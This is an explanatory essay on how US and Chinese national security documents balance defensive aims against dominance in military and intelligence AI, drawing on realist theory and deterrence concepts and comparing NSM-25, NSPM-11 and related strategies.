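# Defense and Dominance in National Security AI Policy

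## What defense and dominance mean in AI policy

National security AI policy covers how governments build, buy and restrict artificial intelligence for their armed forces, spy agencies and cyber units. Governments usually give two reasons for these policies. The first is protection, meaning that AI should help the country stop or survive an attack. The second is advantage, meaning that AI should put the country ahead of its rivals or keep it there. Officials often give both reasons at once, and a single program can serve both aims, but a country can achieve either without the other.

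### What the agencies use AI for

The most publicly documented military AI system is the Maven Smart System, an American software platform that combines data from satellites, drones, radars and documents on one map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how an operator uses it. Image-recognition models find possible targets in live video and draw a yellow box around each. The operator picks one, compares nearby weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, take questions in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

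According to CSIS, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, about ten times as many as they could have hit before. In earlier exercises, a team of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These figures don't show how many of the targets were the right ones. Maven has also spread well beyond targeting. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) lists logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budgeting among Maven's newer uses.

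Intelligence agencies want AI to help with reading and writing. CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said in a speech that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Ellis expects the tools to draft key judgments and flag trends, with human analysts reviewing the results. At US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks, Brigadier General Reid Novotny has the job of bringing AI into both attack and defense. He told Axios in *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) that the command wants to be able to swap models freely and would run a Chinese one if its operators asked for it.

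Much of the newer work relies on general-purpose AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, defines this as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks instead of one specialized job. The most capable of these at any given time are called frontier models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines them by what they can do and sets no fixed threshold for size or training, so which models qualify changes as the technology advances.

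Open-weight models are models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Their developers cannot recall them after release, and users can remove their safeguards more easily than those of a closed model, which stays on a company's servers. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. A government whose only edge is access to the best model may therefore hold that edge for a few months before a comparable model is available to everyone, including its rivals.

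Computing power, or compute, is harder to copy. It includes the specialized chips that train and run AI and the software and infrastructure around them. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal writes that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI chip-cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15 percent.

A rough calculation shows why governments care about those shares. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing from Los Alamos National Laboratory, imagine half a dozen mathematicians looking for a new way to factor large numbers, which would break some codes. At $20,000 a month each, a very efficient team might produce one promising idea a year, for roughly a million dollars. AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidate algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars.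 Even if each attempt has only a tiny fraction of the human team's chance of success, the agents may be better value. The numbers are illustrative, and the argument holds only for problems whose answers are easy to check. For such problems, which the three think include designing explosive charges and tracking submarines, the calculation suggests that the side with more compute can try more ideas.

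### Two aims and a way to tell them apart

Defensive capability is the means to prevent, blunt or recover from an attack. Strategic advantage is a lead over a rival in something that affects the outcome of conflict or bargaining. Defensive capability is an absolute aim, in that a country can judge its safety from a given attack without ranking itself against others, whereas strategic advantage is always relative. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares national power in AI to air power, where a modern fleet would do well against a larger number of aircraft three generations older. If the other side also had modern aircraft, the first fleet would lose that advantage even though it had not changed.

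Dominance is an advantage so large that rivals cannot effectively contest it. American documents also use the word loosely, for leadership of any kind. The most extreme form of dominance, which some writers call a decisive strategic advantage, is a lead that would let its holder impose its will on every rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether AI could technically provide such a lead, and that foreign governments may fear it anyway.

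Overmatch is the Pentagon's term for military capability clearly superior to an opponent's. According to DVIDS's *'Overmatch' is Watchword for Future Joint Force, Admiral Says*, a military news item, the word came from a team studying the lessons of the 2003 Iraq campaign, who wanted a name for the coalition's edge over the Iraqi army. The White House (2017) later defined it in that year's National Security Strategy as enough capability to prevent enemy success and to ensure that American troops will "never be in a fair fight". This definition includes both protection, because it requires preventing enemy success, and superiority, because a fight against an equally strong opponent would be fair. Overmatch still falls short of dominance as defined above, since the same strategy directs the Pentagon to find ways to win "without assured dominance" in the air, at sea, on land, in space and in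 cyberspace.

An aim is absolute if it would still be met even if the rival reached the same level in the capability at issue, and relative if it would not. This test applies to aims rather than equipment because the same piece of equipment can serve several aims.

Patching one's own software is fairly easy to classify. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that the US government work with companies to find, rank and repair flaws before an adversary exploits them. If China repaired its own software equally well, American networks would be no easier to break into, so the aim is absolute. The classification is less clear if China matches the AI that finds the flaws. In May 2026 DefenseScoop reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released, had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, which others might find with similar technology. A rival with an equally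 capable model could use it to break in before the repairs were finished. A defender with a purely absolute aim can therefore still need a head start until the repairs are finished.

Whether missile interceptors, which destroy incoming missiles in flight, serve defense or dominance depends on what the buyer wants them for. If a country wants to protect a city, a rival's interceptors do no harm, because they shoot down missiles aimed at the rival. But a nuclear power also relies on its own missiles getting through in retaliation, and a rival with equally good interceptors weakens that threat. If the country wants to strike first and then shoot down the missiles fired in return, its plan works only while the rival lacks equally good interceptors.

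For an autonomous drone swarm (many small aircraft that coordinate among themselves without a pilot for each), the result of the test can depend on the offense–defense balance. This is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully, given the technology of the time. A coastal state might buy a swarm to sink an invasion fleet, and a rival might build an equal one. The coast would still be safe if sinking ships with drones were much easier than protecting them, but not if the rival could use its swarm to clear the beaches first. If the state instead wants its swarm to win any air battle it chooses to fight, the balance doesn't matter, because the state can't count on winning against an equal swarm.

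Clancy and Naugle model AI competition as a set of levers, some of which raise a country's own capability while others degrade its adversary's. A ban on selling advanced chips to a rival is one of the second kind. Its immediate aim is to create a gap, so it fails if the rival reaches the same level. The test therefore correctly classifies the ban as relative, but it doesn't identify the motive. A government may want the gap for a protective reason, such as keeping the rival's army from acquiring better tools of attack, and much of the dispute over chip controls is about motive.

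In all four cases, it is also hard to know when a rival has reached the same level. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that AI can't be counted easily, as planes or missiles can, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments can look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead. A government that would be content with equality may keep building because it can't tell that it has reached it.

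### Deterrence by denial and by punishment

States also protect themselves through deterrence, which means persuading others not to attack. It works when a potential attacker concludes that the likely losses and risks outweigh the benefits. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) describes the two standard ways of bringing that about. Deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed. A well-patched network deters this way because intruders expect to waste their effort. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation that would outweigh anything the attacker could gain. A submarine carrying nuclear missiles deters this way because it can retaliate for an attack on the homeland, even though it cannot stop one. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder introduced the distinction in 1960.

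The distinction between denial and punishment does not match the one between defense and dominance. Deterrence by punishment does not require superiority, because two equally strong countries will deter each other if each can retaliate. Denial, meanwhile, can grow into a demand for superiority. The 2017 strategy calls for deterrence by denial on the same page as overmatch, and says that adversaries must believe the United States "can and will defeat them—not just punish them". Making an invasion fail takes less than defeating the invader, but the strategy treats them as the same goal. More recent American wording has varied. The Taipei Times (2026) observed that the 2025 National Security Strategy aimed to deter a war over Taiwan "ideally by preserving military overmatch", while the National Defense Strategy two months later did not mention overmatch against China. The later document refers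 to denial along the First Island Chain, the line of islands off the Chinese coast, according to CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration's New National Defense Strategy Say About China?*.

Australians, like Americans, have stretched the word "denial." An article from the Royal Australian Navy (2025) describes the confusion over Australia's strategy of denial. The analyst Richard Dunley criticized the strategy for leaving unclear what denial meant and what kind of conflict the government had in mind.

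AI affects deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial differently. Punishment requires that the victim can still strike back and knows whom to strike. Generous and colleagues worry that an adversary might use AI to find a breakthrough that prevents an American response, or to attack in a way that nobody can confidently trace. To guard against such a breakthrough, they suggest keeping a wide variety of ways to retaliate, so that no single discovery defeats them all, though they concede that this could set off a destabilizing arms race. Denial doesn't require identifying the attacker, because a repaired flaw keeps out everyone who would have used it, but the defender has to know which flaws to repair.

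### How much power is enough

The choice between safety and superiority reflects an old disagreement among realists, the scholars of international relations who start from the fact that no authority above states protects them. Defensive realists, most famously Kenneth Waltz, think a state should seek only enough power to be safe, while offensive realists, led by John Mearsheimer, think a state is safe only when it is far more powerful than its rivals.

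Waltz argues that reaching for too much power backfires. As *Reckless States and Realism* (Mearsheimer, 2009) summarizes his argument, states want above all to survive, so they watch the balance of power closely. When one of them tries to dominate, the others arm themselves or band together and stop it, as happened to Germany and Japan in the twentieth century. Waltz's phrase for this is "Success leads to failure." A sensible state therefore seeks an "appropriate amount of power". On Mearsheimer's reading, this means being somewhat stronger than its likely rivals, because a margin improves its odds of survival. So even the cautious side of this debate wants a modest lead, and the disagreement is over how big the lead should be.

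Mearsheimer replies that no one can say how much power is appropriate. It is hard to estimate how much makes a state safe today, and harder to know whether the same amount will be enough in the future. The surest course is to become so strong that the estimate no longer matters. *Mearsheimer's World* (Snyder, 2002), a review by the same Glenn Snyder who had distinguished the two kinds of deterrence, adds qualifications. Mearsheimer's states expand only when the benefits exceed the costs, and they wait when others block them. Mearsheimer also thinks that dominating the globe is virtually impossible unless a state could devastate its rivals without fear of nuclear retaliation. Otherwise, the most a great power can hope for is to dominate its own region.

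Waltz and Mearsheimer share nearly all their premises but disagree about how much power states seek. Snyder explains the difference by treating power as a means to security, defined as the probability that nobody will violate the state's core interests over some reasonable period. Each additional unit of power raises that probability, and a rational state keeps adding power until the next unit costs more than the added security is worth. Waltz assumes diminishing returns, so his states stop well short of domination, whereas Mearsheimer's states find further gains easier as they grow stronger and have little reason to stop. Snyder objects that this appetite for power doesn't follow from the premises Mearsheimer lists unless great powers also value security far more highly than Waltz supposes, which Mearsheimer leaves unstated. The objection is serious because Mearsheimer presents the drive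 for power as something the international system forces on states whatever their preferences.

Waltz's theory also has a weakness. It allows that states often behave foolishly, and Mearsheimer points to the long record of powers that tried to dominate their regions when, by Waltz's logic, they should not have. Even a government that is satisfied with enough power may have a neighbor that wants more.

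Defensive realists expect states to stop well short of hegemony if geography, technology or social organization favors the defense, according to The National Interest's *The Best Defense*. Nobody has established that AI favors the defense, so their optimism may not apply to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it uncertain whether AI will help cyberattackers or defenders more. AI is also hard to measure, which strengthens Mearsheimer's point about estimating how much power is enough, because a state that cannot measure its rival's strength will want a wider margin for error.

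The analogy is limited because Mearsheimer seems to mean taking territory when he writes of expansion, and a lead in AI takes no land. Snyder observes that seizing land reveals predatory intentions in a way that acquiring arms does not. A lead in AI is closer to an arms buildup, which a rival may read as a precaution or as preparation for an attack. If the rival cannot tell which it is, it will probably arm in response. Theorists call this the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make another feel less safe, even when both want only to keep what they have.

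## How United States documents state the two aims

A rival government trying to work out the purpose of an American AI program can start with what the White House has published. These papers are imperfect evidence, because officials write them for Congress, voters and their own agencies as well as for foreign readers, and a phrase may remain only because nobody objected to it. But several of the papers also give agencies tasks and deadlines, so the choice between "protect", "lead" and "dominate" can matter.

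### The documents before 2025

AI became central to American military planning with the Third Offset Strategy, which Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel launched in November 2014. An offset is a technological lead that makes up for an opponent's larger numbers, so it works only while the opponent lacks the technology. Pentagon planners counted nuclear weapons in the 1950s as the first offset and precision-guided weapons in the 1970s as the second. By 2014 China and Russia had precision weapons too, and Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, looked to AI and autonomous machines to restore the American lead. The strategy sought an advantage over rivals, but for a protective purpose, which Work described as stronger deterrence against conventional war.

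Work later became vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise it and the president. The commission's 2021 final report covers the two aims in separate halves, "Defending America in the AI Era" and "Winning the Technology Competition", a clearer separation than the White House has made since.

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced chips. The country had previously aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. The old policy resembles Waltz's modest margin, and the new one is closer to Mearsheimer's view that no state can know how much is enough. Sullivan did not speak of dominance, but his goal is in one respect more demanding, because a lead can always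 be larger even after a country reaches the point, possible in principle, where rivals cannot contest it. During Trump's first term, the White House had already called "American dominance in science and technology" vital to the country's economic and national security.

The Biden White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (October 2024), known as NSM-25, combines the two aims. It credits the developers of radar and nuclear propulsion with working to "gain a decisive edge and protect national security", as if these were one task. It warns that losing the technological edge would greatly harm American security. But it proposes to measure success by American influence on international norms as well as by the "preeminence" of American technology.

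NSM-25 is fairly open about conflicts between its goals. Agencies had to apply minimum safeguards to "high impact" uses of AI, but there was a waiver process for cases where the safeguards got in the way of a critical mission. NSM-25 also called for precautions in testing whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, so that nobody would misconstrue the tests as "offensive capability development". To learn whether a model can help design a pathogen, an agency has to ask it to, and from outside that may look like weapons research. This is a small case of the security dilemma. The published text of the memorandum that replaced NSM-25 in 2026 doesn't mention this problem.

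Calls to adopt AI faster also predate the second Trump administration. GovCIO Media's *New White House Memo Directs National Security Agencies on AI* quotes Sullivan telling the National Defense University that without faster and wider use of AI, "we risk squandering our hard-earned lead".

### Dominance as official policy

Three days after returning to office, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It commits the country to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of national security, a competitive economy and human flourishing. In this wording, dominance is a means, and security is one of its three purposes. The order's title and opening paragraph refer to "leadership" instead, so it is unclear whether Trump meant anything more by "dominance" than being first.

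The order called for a plan to carry out the policy, and the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) followed in July. Its introduction says the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" because whoever has the largest AI ecosystem, the whole industry from chips to applications, will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Trump, quoted at the front, calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a matter of national security. Taken literally, that phrase describes dominance in the strict sense.

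Many of the plan's recommendations seek a different kind of dominance, something like market share, in which gaining foreign customers counts as success. Trump's advisers wanted allies to build on American technology. They also wanted American open-weight models to become global standards, which in their view gave such models "geostrategic value". Rivals can download these models too, so promoting them makes more sense for a government that wants other countries to depend on its products than for one mainly concerned with stopping rivals from matching its AI.

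The military passages are closer to the usual meaning. They call on the armed forces to "aggressively adopt AI" to keep their "global military preeminence". They also call on the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to regularly compare how far American, competing and hostile security services have adopted AI tools, and to adjust their own programs accordingly. This makes the aim relative, because the right pace for the United States depends on how fast China is moving.

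The plan also acknowledges that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behavior hard to predict and "can make it challenging to use advanced AI in defense". The White House therefore proposed a research program, led by the Pentagon's advanced research agency, on understanding and controlling AI systems. If AI is this hard to predict, a country could have the best models in the world and still be unable to rely on them in war. Yet the plan calls for aggressive adoption alongside this research and does not say whether adoption should wait if the research is slow.

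### A security strategy that rejects domination

The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) covers all of foreign policy, and AI is a small part of it. "First and foremost," the administration wants the "continued survival and safety of the United States" and to protect the country from military attack. It also wants the world's most powerful and technologically advanced military, to deter wars and, if necessary, win them "quickly and decisively".

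The strategy is unusual in explicitly rejecting global domination. Its opening pages say that earlier officials sought "permanent American domination of the entire world", and that pursuing this impossible goal weakened the country. A later passage says the United States "rejects the ill-fated concept of global domination for itself". Elsewhere, though, the administration promises to invest in technology to ensure "military dominance for future generations" and describes the overall goal as "American power and preeminence".

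These passages are more consistent than they first appear. The administration faults earlier officials for taking on too many burdens abroad, so it rejects running the world but still intends the United States to be the strongest country in it. *Rethinking the 2025 White House National Security Strategy*, from the Abu Dhabi think tank TRENDS, also concludes that primacy remains a central objective. The regional policy is close to what Mearsheimer would predict of a great power. The United States "must be preeminent in the Western Hemisphere", while preventing other powers from dominating the globe and, in some cases, their own regions.

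The strategy asks for research to "preserve and advance our advantage" in military technology and includes AI among the fields that will decide the future of military power. It also links advantage directly to protection. The administration calls staying ahead in technology and the economy "the surest way to deter and prevent a large-scale military conflict". The supporting argument is thin. In the passage on peace through strength, the White House says that countries "sufficiently deterred" from threatening American interests will not do so, which is true by definition and does not establish how much strength is sufficient.

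Even the defensive wording can imply superiority. The strategy states, "No adversary or danger should be able to hold America at risk." In nuclear planning, to hold something at risk is to be able to destroy it, and Russia and China can both do that to American cities. Taken strictly, the sentence would require the United States to neutralize their ability to retaliate, which those governments would see as going well beyond defense. The sentence comes at the end of a passage on resilient infrastructure, so it may be about power grids, but a Russian or Chinese planner could not be sure of that.

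### The June 2026 memorandum

On June 5, 2026, Trump replaced NSM-25 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). According to its purpose section, AI can protect American troops, make operations precise enough to spare civilians, and "maintain technical overmatch against our adversaries and strategic competitors". The section ends with a promise of "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries".

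The defensive language in NSPM-11 is mostly about protecting soldiers and the AI systems they use. It refers to the population at home indirectly, in the phrase "those who safeguard America and the American way of life". This may be because the memorandum deals with how agencies acquire and use AI, while other documents cover defense of the homeland. Still, the memorandum describes the advantage much more fully than the danger it is supposed to guard against.

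Trump organized the policy under four pillars. *Adoption* means getting the most advanced frontier models to national security staff "without delay", and is the pillar that mentions overmatch. *Adaptation* means using commercial or open-source products where possible and building custom systems where security or the mission requires it. *Assurance* covers the testing and safeguards that show a system works and can be controlled. For example, systems must keep working outside the conditions their designers intended, and operators must be able to monitor and correct them. *Accountability* makes commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use, and prohibits using AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance.

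The clearest gap that NSPM-11 orders agencies to close is the domestic one between the AI available to the public and the AI available to national security staff. New purchasing rules are meant to close it. According to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), the White House increasingly believed that its agencies were adopting frontier AI too slowly while China and other rivals looked for ways to build their own versions. In the Pentagon's AI strategy that January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already pressed the armed forces to speed up.

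NSPM-11 also orders agencies to help companies protect their models from theft, including by distillation, in which one AI system repeatedly queries another to imitate it. Government Executive reports that in April the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation. By the test in the previous section, the aim of this order is largely relative, even though it sounds defensive, because the order would be much less useful if China could build equally good models without copying.

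### Three readings of the memorandum

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz give two sympathetic but different assessments of the memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations. Vinh Nguyen was the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency. Nguyen argues that because the government depends on models and computing power that private companies built and it cannot replicate, it has to use the technology quickly and also find ways to trust it. In Nguyen's reading, the memorandum treats speed and safeguards "as joint requirements rather than a trade-off".

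NSPM-11 departs less from the Biden approach than Nguyen suggests. Under Biden, a civilian standards body tested frontier models if their developers agreed, while under NSPM-11 the security agencies will do the testing and write assurance into their contracts. But in NSM-25 the White House had already excluded AI the government might use for national security from the civilian body's role, and had required each agency to evaluate such systems itself. Trump mostly added a push for common test methods and a dedicated test range.

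Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging military technology, finds "more continuity than change" in the memorandum. Both presidents wanted a human chain of command to answer for what AI systems do, as experts from both parties had urged for years. Horowitz questions whether anyone will trust this administration to follow its own rules, given how broadly it interprets presidential power. Nguyen has a related worry and asks Congress to put the main safeguards into law and fund independent evaluation.

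Critics see a bigger change. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) notes that the framework accompanying NSM-25 banned some uses of AI, identified high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. NSPM-11 contains nothing comparable, and its promise to respect the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens" leaves out noncitizens whom the Constitution also protects. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) similarly describes a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. But Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed the order in Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*.

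Horowitz and EPIC can both be right because they compare different parts of the two memoranda. The later memorandum keeps the broad aims and the human chain of command but drops the list of banned uses. In place of the list, Trump ordered officials to write a new governance policy within 90 days. The policy must include reporting requirements, but the published order does not require it to ban anything.

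Nguyen's description fits the text but also reveals a weakness in it, because two joint requirements can still conflict. If a new model is ready in March and its tests will finish in June, a commander has to choose, and NSPM-11 offers little guidance beyond telling agencies to remove "unnecessary" barriers. NSM-25 had a waiver process for risky uses, which allowed for conflicts between safeguards and missions. NSPM-11 provides waivers only for contracts with companies that have violated its policies.

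### Why the August 2026 strategy matters most

The White House published a broader document, the *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), on August 18, 2026. Congress had required it by law, and it was the first to carry that title since the Clinton administration's version of 1995, according to Willrich (2026) in *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy*. It matters most here because it allows for deciding not to compete. The administration promises regular assessments of new technologies to help it decide when to seek a lead, when to keep rivals from gaining one, and when "mutual restraint" would suit the United States better. The earlier Trump documents on AI almost always treat a bigger lead as better.

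The goals for the battlefield also differ by technology. The administration wants "clear technological superiority" under the sea and in space, but only "competitive advantage" in AI and autonomy, a field it notes is changing rapidly. The difference may be an accident of drafting, since the administration uses "dominance" for all these areas in the next paragraphs. If it was deliberate, the administration expects a smaller or less secure lead in AI than in submarines. That would be realistic, given how soon open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones.

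The aim at home is to prevent any adversary from seriously harming the country "without first challenging our superior military on the battlefield". This covers missile defense, nuclear forces that can survive an attack, protection of computer networks and defense against biological weapons. For the most part, the administration expects the technologies that win battles to serve these purposes too, so it is hard to tell from a research budget which aim the money is for.

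The strategy promises not to "reflexively mirror an adversary's offensive systems" where American technology "already provides a cheaper defensive counter". For example, if a rival built thousands of small attack drones, the reflexive response would be to build thousands more. A microwave weapon that disables drones in groups might be cheaper, and high-power microwaves are on the strategy's list of critical technologies. But the promise applies only where the United States already has a technological edge. A country that was behind might have no cheaper defense to choose.

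The administration also hopes to influence what rivals buy. It expects that combining a few very advanced strike weapons with many cheap ones will lead competitors to spend more on air and missile defenses and less on weapons that threaten Americans. For example, if $1 billion spent on bombers led a rival to spend $3 billion on radars and interceptors, the rival would have $3 billion less for missiles, and the United States would be better off even if the bombers never flew. The offensive program therefore has a partly defensive purpose, but it works only if the rival responds as predicted. A rival that feared for its ability to retaliate might build more missiles instead. The White House requires planners to "anticipate and account for adversary responses" but does not discuss this possibility.

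The same logic works against the United States. The strategy calls for a national missile shield, Golden Dome. If Russia or China can add a missile for less than it costs to intercept one, they will push the United States to spend money on defense, just as the administration hopes to do to them. The White House conceded in the 2025 security strategy that recent wars had exposed a "huge gap" between cheap drones and missiles and the expensive systems needed to stop them. The August strategy warns against competitions in which a rival can answer American moves with less effort, but it does not discuss whether Golden Dome is one of them.

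Some of the plans would pass the test for an absolute aim. Under the heading of resilience, the administration wants important systems to have backups in different places, reserves to deploy after an attack, and several technologies for the same job. Its model is the American nuclear force, with bombers, land-based missiles and submarine-launched missiles, because "No single breakthrough defeats all three." Generous and colleagues recommended the same variety as protection against an AI-assisted discovery. If China arranged its power grid or communications this way, American systems would be no easier to disrupt.

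Resilience also includes leading in technologies whose military importance is still uncertain, such as AI. The administration says that approaching artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking, might bring "fundamentally new opportunities and threats". Being ahead lowers the chance of being surprised by a breakthrough elsewhere, which is a protective reason to seek a lead. The same reasoning rules out a slowdown, since resilience "cannot mean halting technological progress". Avoiding surprise is a weaker reason to seek a large lead, because a country could do it with a small lead, or possibly none, if it stayed near the front of the research and well informed about everyone else's.

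As examples of mutual restraint, the White House cites the bans on biological and chemical weapons and on stationing weapons of mass destruction in space. It proposes no such limit for AI and gives no rule for choosing among competition, denial and restraint. It leaves the details to separate plans for each technology.

### The documents compared

The table sets the main documents side by side.

| Document | Defensive aim | Dominance aim | Trade-off admitted |
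|---|---|---|---|
| NSM-25, October 2024 | Guard American AI from foreign spies; test models for weapons risks | Keep a technological "edge"; lead the world in responsible use | Safeguards may obstruct missions; rivals may mistake safety tests for weapons work |
| Executive Order 14179, January 2025 | "National security", one of three purposes | "Global AI dominance" | None |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Prevent theft and misuse of AI | "Unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance | Unpredictable AI is hard to use in defense |
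| National Security Strategy, November 2025 | Survival, safety and protection from attack | "Preeminence", while rejecting "global domination" | Seeking to dominate the world weakened the country; defenses can cost far more than the weapons they stop |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Protect troops; keep AI systems secure and controllable | "Decisive and enduring AI advantage"; overmatch | None between speed and safeguards |
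| National Security Science and Technology Strategy, August 2026 | Prevent serious harm to the homeland; build resilience | "Competitive advantage" in military AI; "clear" superiority undersea and in space | Some competitions use up money without improving security |

Since 2025, the documents have acknowledged trade-offs involving money, reliability and overcommitment abroad. None of the Trump documents discusses the risk that an American lead might frighten a rival into doing something dangerous. The August strategy comes closest, with a remark that new technology could "upset strategic stability", and it proposes hedging against that possibility.

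### Whether "dominance" sets policy

Some uses of "dominance" are plainly loose. The fact sheet on NSPM-11, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, has a heading "Driving American AI Dominance". The items under it include agreements to put eight companies' AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. They also include proposed legislation on protecting children, supporting creators and defending free speech, none of which would give the United States a lead that China could not contest. Three days before he signed NSPM-11, Trump wrote of a cybersecurity effort that "enhances both our national security and our global AI dominance" in Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

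In Executive Order 14179, the word "dominance" had a practical effect. Trump told senior officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and identify whatever was inconsistent with the policy of dominance or stood in its way. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those measures as appropriate. An official could still have defended a safeguard as serving national security, because the sentence that set out the policy also named national security as a purpose. But the official would have had to justify the safeguard, and the review might have been different if protection had been the only goal.

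The record on building things is weaker. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reports that by August 27, 2026, the administration had completed a public output for seven of the plan's 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54. Another nine were in progress, and the Wilson Center could not verify the remaining 33 from public sources. Most of the activity was guidance, calls for information, funding announcements and similar paperwork. The audit found selected sites and new permitting procedures but no completed data centers or new power supply attributable to the plan. The Wilson Center blames this mainly on how hard it has become to build anything large in the United States. The figures are therefore weak evidence of whether officials were serious, but they show that a year of official commitment to dominance produced much more administration than infrastructure.

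American officials wanted a lead before "dominance" became the stated aim. Sullivan sought the largest possible lead in the most important technologies under President Biden, who said little about dominance. Safeguards changed more than ambition between the Biden and Trump administrations. So far, the aim of dominance has guided agencies more on which rules to drop than on what to achieve. None of the documents specifies how far ahead the United States needs to be or how to tell when it has reached that point.

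Foreign governments have less reason to treat the word "dominance" as rhetoric. A presidential directive to the American military and intelligence agencies promises a decisive and enduring advantage "against any and all adversaries." Chinese officials might accept that dominance sometimes means selling more software, but China would be taking a risk if it assumed that Trump didn't mean what the directive says.

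## How China and other governments describe AI and security

Chinese officials almost never write that China wants to dominate anything. China has officially opposed hegemony for decades, and stating a goal of dominance would contradict that position. American planners therefore have to read Chinese documents differently from the way Chinese planners read NSPM-11, by asking whether China wants more than it admits.

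### The 2017 plan and "intelligentized" war

The State Council, China's cabinet, set the country's direction on AI in July 2017 with the New Generation AI Development Plan, available in English in *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017). Most of the plan is industrial policy, with passages on smart orchards, courts and care for the elderly. But its opening lines list building China's "first-mover advantage" in AI as a goal, and its timetable is competitive. China was to draw level with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025 and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The 2030 goal is relative because only one country can be the primary center.

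China's reasons for pursuing AI were partly protective. The State Council said that the major developed countries already treated AI as a way to protect national security, and that China's own security situation had become more complex. It also admitted that China lacked high-end chips and original results in basic theory. A country that starts behind takes much the same steps whether it wants equality or a lead, so China's early progress did not show which one it wanted. Its goal for 2030 shows that it wanted a lead, at least in industry.

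The State Council's document covers military uses in one short section. The State Council wanted AI to support command decisions, war-gaming and defense equipment, and wanted civilian researchers to join military projects. It repeated this request under the principle "Open-Source and Open", which includes sharing between Chinese civilians and the military as well as with the world.

Two years later, *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019), a defense white paper from China's State Council Information Office, covered the armed forces more fully. It contains the much-quoted line that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The Chinese term is *zhinenghua*, which the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"* translates as "intelligentized". The term refers to the last of three stages in which China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army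 (PLA), expect to modernize. Mechanization brought in modern machinery, informatization adds networks and data, and intelligentization adds AI.

According to China's 2019 defense white paper, the PLA had not finished the first stage of its modernization and risked being surprised by new technology. The paper said the PLA "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries." The government planned to modernize it by 2035 and to have "world-class forces" by the middle of the century. The paper doesn't specify whether "world-class" means as good as the American military or better.

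Much of China's case for modernizing its military rested on what other countries were doing. China's State Council Information Office described the United States as "in pursuit of absolute military superiority", and Russia, which was also building up its forces, as "striving to safeguard its strategic security space". It wrote that major countries were developing new forces to seize the "strategic commanding heights". Two years earlier, the State Council had used "commanding heights" for China's own goal in AI. NIDS, a Japanese government institute for defense research, notes that Chinese writing on intelligent warfare often cites American and Russian work as precedent. One text cited a 2013 American robotics roadmap and a 2014 Russian plan. Robert Work had similarly justified the Third Offset by pointing to Chinese and Russian precision weapons.

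### Active defense

China calls its military policy "active defense". Its 2019 white paper says that "we will not attack unless we are attacked", but that China will certainly strike back if it is. It also says the policy unites strategic defense with offense "at operational and tactical levels". Strategy concerns whether and why a country goes to war, operations are the campaigns within the war, and tactics are the individual fights. China therefore promises not to start a war, but its forces may bomb, blockade or invade once it judges that one has begun.

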